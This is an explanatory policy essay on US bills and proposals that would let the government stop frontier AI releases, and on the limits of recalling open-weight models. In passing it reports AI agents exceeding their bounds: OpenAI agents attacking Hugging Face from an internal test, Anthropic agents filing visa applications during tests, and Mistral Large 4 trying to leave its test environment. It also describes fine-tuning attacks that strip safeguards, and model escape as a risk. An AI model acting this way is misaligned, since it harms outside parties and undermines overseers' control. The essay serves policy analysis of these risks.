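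Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also said they would try to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force, and he has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

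On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the securities regulator, leads it with three other officials. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days from its creation, until the beginning of February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations.

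On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on some dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models out of systems they should not enter.
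- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the companies had only four weeks to find an auditor, and none of the deadlines is for a finished audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It would also choose its own auditor, as in Illinois, but without a statute forbidding fees that depend on the findings.

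The auditors are also asked a limited question, which is whether a system works as its designers intended. A system that does can still be dangerous if the designers accepted too much risk. Lutnick said in June that he feared a foreign government would misuse Fable 5, and an auditor who confirmed that the model behaved as designed would not have addressed that fear.

Clayton has talked about going further. In October he said that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports and that Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. One reason for considering the reports was that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Mandatory reports would let officials learn of such events sooner, but wouldn't give them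 the power to stop a release. They still have only the export law that Commerce used in June for that, unless Congress passes one of the bills written partly in response to its use.

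## Bills that would let the US government stop a release

Several proposals in Congress would have given the government a power designed specifically to stop AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. They came from members of both parties and from Anthropic. They differ most in how they treat unclear evidence, and evidence in AI safety is usually unclear.

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on where the law places the burden of proof and what default it sets. The side with the burden of proof loses if nobody can show whether the model is safe. The default applies if the responsible official or judge never makes a decision.

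### Three designs

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator inside the Commerce Department would run the system, relying on independent verification organisations. Schiff wants a rule that binds every company because he thinks a careful one will fall behind its rivals. In October he blamed "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem across the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

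The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, review AI models before deployment. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the NSA access to its model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

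Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts summarises it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would test their models and publish reports, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review them. Developers would not need approval to release a model. To stop one, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and it could do so only if the model posed what the summary calls a "foreseeable, near-term risk" of a disaster that caused more than $1 billion in damage or left more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

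| | MONITOR Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden of proof | The developer | The developer must submit to review, but the NSA must finish on time and say what to change | The government |
| What evidence counts | Assessments by independent verification organisations | The NSA's own review, plus the developer's information on training, tests and deployment plans | Evidence of a near-term catastrophe of one of three kinds |
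| Who reviews it | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The NSA | The Commerce Department, then a federal judge |
| What happens if nobody decides | The model waits | The developer may deploy after the deadline | The developer may deploy at once |
| Whether it covers internal deployment | The approval rule applies to release | Only if the law counts internal use as deployment | Possibly, since a judge could halt a model's "release or use" |

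None of the three clearly covers the situation of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an internal test.

### When nobody decides

In September 1960, a company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a new drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, did not yet know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she thought the company had not shown that it was safe. Each time the 60 days were about to run out, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still doing this in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe deformities in babies. The following year, Congress began requiring the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold.

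The American AI Security Act would bring back something like the rule for new drugs in the US before 1962, when an application took effect automatically unless the regulator objected in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market under that rule by repeatedly rejecting its application as incomplete, which restarted the clock. A determined NSA reviewer might do the same if the final rules let her. If they didn't, a developer could release its system once the deadline passed, even if the NSA hadn't finished its review.

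OpenAI proposed a weaker version in June 2026. Its blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI's capacity to keep up limits how effective such a requirement can be.

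The same is true of the NSA. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each needed four reviews a year, including those for substantial modifications, and each review took a team 60 days, the NSA would need more than three teams working all year. It would need more if rival companies launched in the same month, as they often do. An administration that disliked the law could weaken it by not hiring these teams.

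MONITOR has the opposite problem, because an understaffed regulator would delay every model. Congress could reduce the delays by treating the regulator's silence as approval after a deadline, as it did for stablecoin issuers, but a model could then be released if the regulator did nothing, much as under Gottheimer's bill.

### One uncertain result under three rules

Marmot, a hypothetical model due out on 1 March 2028, can illustrate how much the choice of rule matters. On 31 January its developer gives access to outside testers and whichever officials the law names. The testers get past the safeguards, and Marmot shuts down a simulated power grid in 4 of 50 attempts. The simulation lacks some protections that real grids have. The developer thinks the attack would fail on a real grid, but the testers aren't sure. Their best guess is a 2 per cent chance that someone will use Marmot to cause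 more than $1 billion in damage within a year.

Under the MONITOR Act, Marmot would probably miss its launch date. The regulator could withhold approval until the developer repeated the test on a more realistic grid or blocked the method the testers used. A lenient regulator might accept a 2 per cent risk, but it would be accountable for that decision.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have until 1 March, or until 31 March if it took the extra 30 days. Its staff presumably know more than the testers about how real attacks on power grids work, so they might settle the question. If they recommended a stronger safeguard, the developer would generally have to add it. If they were still undecided on 31 March, the developer could release Marmot the next day.

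Under Anthropic's draft, Marmot would be released on 1 March unless Commerce first persuaded a judge to block it. If the testers were registered as evaluators and considered the risk imminent, they would have to report the result within 72 hours. Commerce's lawyers would have to rely on four successes in a simplified simulation, and the developer's lawyers would ask about the protections missing from it. The judge would probably refuse to block the release.

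The judge's decision would also depend on what "risk" means. Baker Botts gives the draft's threshold for the size of the harm but no threshold for its probability. On a literal reading, a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 billion is a foreseeable risk of that loss. A judge who took "risk" to mean that the damage must be likely would need far stronger evidence.

Whether Marmot's developer or the government should carry the burden depends on how often models with this kind of evidence turn out to be dangerous. Suppose 100 models produced the same result and 2 of them were dangerous, and that a needless delay costs $100 million and a disaster costs $10 billion. Stopping all 100 for further work would needlessly delay 98 safe models and cost $9.8 billion, while releasing them all would let out the 2 dangerous ones and cost $20 billion. With these costs, the developer should carry the burden if more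 than about one such model in a hundred is dangerous. Nobody knows the real fraction, and people who disagree about licensing often have very different guesses.

### Amodei's comparison with aviation

Anthropic published its own policy framework on 10 June, two days before the government made it suspend Fable 5. An accompanying essay by Amodei proposed a testing regime like the FAA's, under which the government could block a model that failed or reverse its deployment.

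The FAA can ground an airliner that it has already certified. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers would be even easier to take out of service.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on evidence. Aircraft engineers design for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but AI developers can't yet estimate a comparable figure. Even with better evidence, the FAA can miss a danger if it relies on the manufacturer's account. Boeing did not fully tell the agency how much control it had given one piece of the 737 MAX's flight software, which contributed to both crashes.

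Anthropic's draft bill differs from aviation regulation on the most important point, the burden of proof. The government would have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas Boeing must show that an airliner is safe.

The June framework was less definite. Anthropic (2026) offered legislators a range of options and said there was "much room for debate". One option would let an agency act if it found any of these violations:

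- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The first three concern the quality of the evidence, so an agency could act without showing that anything was dangerous. For example, if Marmot's evaluator had only three days, as Apollo did with Astra, the agency could stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. According to Baker Botts's summary, the draft allows the government to block a model only because of the danger it poses. A developer that produced little evidence might face other penalties, but it would also leave Commerce with little evidence to show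 a judge.

The draft is narrower in other ways. Its grounds for stopping a model omit a fourth risk that the framework covered, the automation of AI research. The framework also listed a lawsuit as only one possible safeguard against an overbearing agency, and would have allowed temporary orders before a judgment if a catastrophe was imminent. Under the draft, Commerce can act only through the court.

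The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Together, these two rules would have prevented the June order, which Commerce issued by letter without involving a judge. Anthropic had a good reason to want the rules after losing its best models for eighteen days, though they would also suit a company that wanted to avoid having a regulator.

The framework opposed any federal override of state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This is consistent with the framework only if the draft's rules are strong enough, which is doubtful because little in the draft would let the government stop a model.

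Amodei moved back towards the aviation model on 30 November, when he published an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams, it would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally, and would let the government block models that independent testing finds unsafe. He also suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The outline is much closer to Schiff's bill than to the draft Amodei's own company was circulating that autumn.

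### Other proposals in Congress

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the new bills. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Its sponsors say this power is reserved for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

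As introduced, the FRONTIER Act provided for audits and incident reports. It also included an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill to preserve stronger state laws, but her Republican co-author has not signed on to the revision. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

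Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would apply after deployment. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Marmot's developer earns about $11 million a day, so it could treat the fines in the state laws as a minor business expense, but not this penalty.

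An earlier bill would have barred deployment unless the developer took part in tests run by the Energy Department, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That condition is much easier to meet than a requirement to pass the tests.

Senate leaders had also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the talks involved Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by mid-September, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

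### Delay and competition with China

Waiting for approval delays a model's benefits, such as finding flaws in hospital software. Frontier models also go out of date within months, so a 60-day review could take up a good part of a model's useful life. The American AI Security Act would require a new review before a developer could deploy a substantially modified model, so a developer that found a flaw in its safeguards might have to wait two months to release the fix. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) argued more broadly that the many requirements in an early state bill would make frontier models hard to commercialise.

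A bill could exempt urgent repairs, and a wait of about two months, the average for chatbot developers in Beijing, seems bearable. Anthropic voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A wait with no fixed end would be much worse, because a company could not plan a launch or promise anything to its customers. Supporters of MONITOR therefore have a weaker answer to the objection than supporters of a deadline do.

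The objection about China is harder to answer because American law can't slow Chinese developers. If they are only a few months behind, a two-month wait before every American release could erase much of the American lead, and the most widely used models might come from companies that never faced a test for catastrophic risk. Trump has often cited global competition when resisting AI rules. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because, in his words, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

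The usual reply is that a release condition delays the product but not the research. While the NSA examines Marmot, its developer can still use it to build the next model. The government could use Marmot too. China also makes its companies wait before releasing a chatbot to the public, though for different reasons.

This reply doesn't work for a law that covers internal deployment, such as the SAFE AI draft, which would let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Supporters of such a law have to argue that some research is too dangerous to hurry, even in a race. They could add that speed gives little advantage if the other side can copy the result. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American model weights. If it is, better security would do more to preserve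 the American lead than launching earlier.

### Capture and political misuse

Large companies could gain from a licensing rule in two ways. First, they could influence the regulator, which would depend on them for models, methods and skilled staff. Khan warns that a regulator that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. Second, the rule could protect them from new rivals. A start-up might grow freely for years, then face audits and evaluations just as it became a serious competitor.

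Size thresholds address much of the second worry. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Companies of that size can afford an evaluation. Their influence over the regulator is harder to prevent. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed binding rule, take comments from anyone and give reasons for the final version, which at least lets outsiders see what the companies asked for. But few people outside the companies know enough to argue with them.

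Even some people who want strict rules worry about political misuse. A president could block a model because its developer had refused a military contract or because its answers embarrassed him, and officials could cite secret evidence to justify the decision. The American AI Security Act seems especially open to such misuse because the NSA does so much of its work in secret. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might prefer to keep quiet about a security flaw that a model had found.

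Supporters can reply that the government already has such a power, as Anthropic learned in June, and uses it without a published standard. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A law could require the government to give written reasons, apply the same tests to every developer, and allow a quick appeal to a court. Anthropic's June framework included a rule of this kind, under which no developer could be disadvantaged for reasons unrelated to its evaluation record or its models' dangerous abilities.

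A right of appeal may still do little for a company whose model loses its market while the case goes on. Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring the government to win in court before it can block a model. This gives the best protection against a vindictive president, but it would allow a dangerous model to be released whenever the evidence is unclear. A possible compromise would let an agency suspend a model for, say, 14 days, after which the suspension would end unless a judge extended it. The June framework's temporary orders would work roughly this way.

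### Too few qualified reviewers

A release condition needs reviewers who can tell a sound evaluation from a poor one, and most people with that skill work for the companies they would be reviewing. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators "does not yet exist". If Congress required approval now, reviewers might copy the developers' conclusions or reject anything they didn't understand.

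The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects demand for verifiers to create a supply of them. It argues that licensed private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would attract former AI company engineers, insurance industry veterans and experts from government safety institutes. It traces the idea of licensing private verifiers to Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who proposed in 2023 that governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

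Verifiers who compete for clients may do so by being lenient, as Shariah boards and financial auditors sometimes have. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Khan suggests the simpler option of a government team, which might be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five frontier developers to review. The government would have to pay enough to recruit that team, but the team would be small.

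Even good reviewers would lack some of the tests they need. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how fast AI systems improve their successors. More staff would help a great deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons, where testers have at least some useful methods. For loss of control, the regulator would have to rely on judgement, and most cases would then depend on which side had the burden of proof. The lack of tests is the most serious objection to licensing now, though it applies equally to letting developers decide for themselves.

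### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that the old Congress has not passed when the new one meets in January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If every Democrat supported it, four Republicans would be enough. Trump could then veto it, and an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives would have to vote against him. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate but not enough votes to override a veto, unless Congress weakened the rules until they were of little use.

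The Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to keep the subject for their own committees. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wants to suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules, and to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should replace state ones, or on which ideas belong in a final bill, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

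Narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Wiblin sees signs that supermajorities might support whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants his shutdown bill passed before the outgoing Congress ends. The bill would let officials stop a model after a disaster had begun, but developers could still release models without approval.

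## Open-weight models and copies that cannot be recalled

On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model designed to help organisations find and repair security flaws. Even if Mistral deleted the file and closed its own service, anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that it is "impossible to contain access" once a model is out.

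A release condition for an open-weight model can apply only before the first upload. Powers to act after release are much less effective. The European Commission can request a recall, and the US Commerce Department got Claude Fable 5 taken offline within hours, but neither could delete a copy of an open-weight model that someone had already downloaded.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show how hosted and open-weight models differ. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the old one. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but it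 couldn't make anyone switch.

### Seven minutes per copy

Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Suppose someone stores it in a common compressed form, with four bits for each parameter:

1. A trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes. Compressed files also contain some scaling factors, so the total is roughly 525 gigabytes, or 4,200 gigabits.
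2. A fast business connection carries 10 gigabits per second, so one copy takes 420 seconds, or seven minutes.
3. If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person every seven minutes, the number of copies doubles each time. After ten rounds, or 70 minutes, there are 1,024.

Files don't spread in such neat rounds. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would take almost 12 hours to transfer one copy, while a large hosting site can serve many people at once. But no government is likely to notice a problem, investigate it and issue an order in 70 minutes. The Commerce Department took three days to act against Fable 5. Every copy also works as well as the first, unlike the duplicate stablecoins of 2022, which were worthless because nobody would redeem them.

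Running the model is harder than storing it. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, so it won't run on an ordinary home computer. A university, a company or a well-funded criminal group could still buy or rent a machine with eight graphics processors.

### Tests of the original and altered versions

People who download a model often change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples, such as a hospital's records or a company's code. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labelled descendants of four small open models on Hugging Face. Other versions are unlabelled or never made public.

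A safety report describes the model as it was when tested. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but this figure may not hold for an altered version. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, including five that researchers had specially hardened against alteration, at least one kind of alteration pushed the score above 0.74 without reducing the result on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than a tenth. Mistral Large 4 is more than a hundred times larger than any of these models, so the exact scores may not apply to it.

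Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the person doing it means no harm. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety, leave it unchanged or improve it. Google's Gemma got worse in all 11 safety categories, while Meta's Llama held up best. A regulator therefore can't allow for later changes by deducting a fixed amount from the original model's safety results.

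Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to be a longer-lasting safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text related to biological threats. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back. Casper and colleagues call the method promising but note several limits. Thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook. It is also unclear whether the method would work for hacking, because attacking a program and defending it require much the same knowledge.

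Developers rarely publish evidence about altered versions of their open models. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported, before release, how it behaved after hostile fine-tuning. Modifying an open model is one of the main ways people use it, so a safety case that covers only the unmodified model is incomplete.

The documents released with open-weight models often don't restrict how the models may be used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a document describing the model, but only 21.2 per cent of the cards referred to an acceptable-use policy. More than 60 per cent of the models came with standard open-source licences, which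 don't allow restrictions on use. A stricter licence might not help much, because copyright generally requires a human author and courts haven't settled whether it covers model weights.

Mistral's licence lets people modify Large 4 and use it commercially, but they need a separate agreement to offer it to others as a service. Mistral can probably enforce that requirement against a cloud company, but it would have much more trouble finding, let alone suing, a criminal who has removed the safeguards.

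### The lead of closed models

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Earlier work cited by Casper and colleagues estimated six to twelve months, so the gap may have narrowed, although the estimates use different methods.

If these estimates are right, a rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of closed models delays its spread by months unless the rule also covers open ones. OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity in September 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model could match it between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess because a lag measured on test tasks may not hold for the hardest attacks on real systems.

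The delay is still useful if defenders get the closed model early and fix the flaws it finds. But a two-month wait for approval that applied only to closed models would use up half of a four-month lead.

Comparisons between open and closed models can also mislead. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral says its model solved 93 per cent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra scored near zero. The two closed models scored so low because they refused parts of the task. Their scores are evidence of what an ordinary customer can get them to do, but little evidence of their ability.

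### Stolen weights and imitated answers

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them if someone with authorised access leaks them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone with access posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early version of a Mistral model, which then appeared online.

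Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any safeguards that are separate from the model, such as classifiers. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5, for example, would effectively have Mythos 5, since the two differ only in their safeguards. A regulator who approved a model because of its classifiers would therefore also need evidence that the developer could keep the weights secure.

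A larger file takes longer to steal, which gives security staff more time to notice. If a developer limits the data leaving its secure network to 10 megabits per second, 525 gigabytes take almost five days to get out. At 1 megabit per second, they take about seven weeks. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in Congress, aims to protect American AI technology from espionage and theft, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer.

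A rival can also imitate a model without access to its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports on a congressional investigation that ended in November 2026. According to the investigators' report, some Chinese developers had collected answers from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The US Treasury Secretary had said in July that companies guilty of such theft could face sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The allegation is plausible, but the published accounts don't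 show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation rather than its developer's own work.

Even a hosted model can't be fully recalled once its outputs have been used to train another model, a practice called distillation. A developer can close a fraudulent account, but the account holder keeps the model's answers. If a regulator suspended the original model after a month, the suspension wouldn't affect a rival trained on that month's output. The rival would need its own safety evidence, because it would be a different model and might have learned the original's skills without learning when to refuse.

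### The export controls on encryption

Governments have tried before to control software that anyone could copy. The closest precedent is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classified most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed an export licence from the State Department before they could release a strong version to foreign customers.

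In June 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then PGP was in use all over the world.

The rules also led to odd distinctions. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook that contained encryption programs but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same programs. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this by printing the source code of PGP as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program.

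Companies that obeyed the rules sold weaker products abroad. Netscape's export browser used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher with access to about 120 workstations found the key to one message in eight days. The weak versions caused trouble long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

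Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the controls in court, arguing that the First Amendment protected source code as speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and so did an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. After that, people who published encryption source code mostly had only to send the government a copy or a web address, rather than get permission first.

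Opponents of controls on open-weight models conclude from the history of encryption controls that the state will fail to stop the models spreading and will handicap its own companies by trying. They are right about what happens after a model is published. The lesson applies less well before publication, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power that few organisations can afford, whereas a competent programmer could write strong encryption at home from published mathematics. A government can find those organisations and inspect their work before they upload anything.

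The harms also differ. Strong encryption mainly protected people, including criminals, from being overheard, and it made online shopping and banking safe. A model that can break into a power grid might hurt people who have never used the model. When officials in the 1990s couldn't read a suspect's email, they had other ways to investigate, but restoring electricity to a city is harder than working around encryption.

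Weights may also have a weaker claim than source code to count as speech. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, as Bernstein argued, but nobody can read a trillion parameters. At 5,000 characters a page, a printed copy of the 525-gigabyte file would fill about 210 million pages. American courts haven't settled whether weights are speech. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that an outright ban on freely available Chinese models could conflict with the First Amendment.

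The American government has so far been reluctant to restrict open-weight models. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Why developers and users want open weights

Publishing a model's weights makes safety evidence much easier to check, because anyone can download the exact file that the developer tested, repeat the test, and examine the model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues note that researchers elsewhere did this with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier when it came out. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the access that the developer gives them. But once the weights are public, no one can stop deployment if a researcher finds something alarming.

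Open models also make the industry more competitive. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot AI's Kimi. The Straits Times reported that the three most heavily used models in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese. Companies choose these models because they are cheap and good enough. Companies also can't lose a downloaded model overnight, the way Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. This matters a great deal to European governments and companies that don't want to depend on decisions in Washington.

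Mistral argues mainly that open models help defenders. A security engineer often has to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it, and closed models may refuse to help. With an open model, a hospital can do this work on its own machines and by its own rules. The argument is sound for an ordinary company that can't get special access, but weaker for organisations that can join a programme for vetted defenders, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue.

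Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, news.at reports. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on how quickly people install security patches. A bank may patch a flaw in a day, but a small water company may take a year, and an attacker needs to find only one unpatched system.

Defenders of an open release can also say that it adds little risk if equally capable open models already exist. Chinese open models rank above Large 4 on the general index that Mistral cites, so attackers already had alternatives. This is the right comparison for a single decision, but every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the previous release. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, none will appear to add much risk, even if the combined increase is large.

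Both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed American executives' warnings about existential risk as self-serving, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. Mistral also earns money from customers who want open weights.

### Testing before the upload

On 6 October, Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 through its API and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, security experts and government authorities were to test a less restricted version. Mistral released the weights 23 days after the preview and said the tests had helped it improve the model.

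Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because a developer can watch how people use a model and still change its plans. Mistral's timetable allowed for this, but the company had announced the end of October as its target before the tests were complete. The published accounts don't mention anyone outside the company who could have stopped the upload. Stock also said that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, that this was expected, and that the company had prevented it. An outside reviewer might have accepted that explanation or wanted a few more weeks to look into it.

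European law may require more than Mistral's voluntary tests. The AI Act gives openly licensed models some exemptions, but not if they pose systemic risk, and news.at could not tell from Mistral's documents how Large 4 is classified. The model uses about 52 billion of its parameters for each token, a short piece of text. Training normally takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Large 4 would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations if Mistral trained it on more than about 32 trillion tokens. Mistral would then have to give the AI Office a safety report by the day of release, but it wouldn't need approval.

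A stricter law could require better evidence before a model's weights are uploaded than before a hosted release, because a mistaken upload is much harder to correct. In the earlier example, 100 models have the same unclear test result and 2 of them are dangerous. Holding back all 100 costs $9.8 billion in needless delays, and each disaster costs $10 billion.

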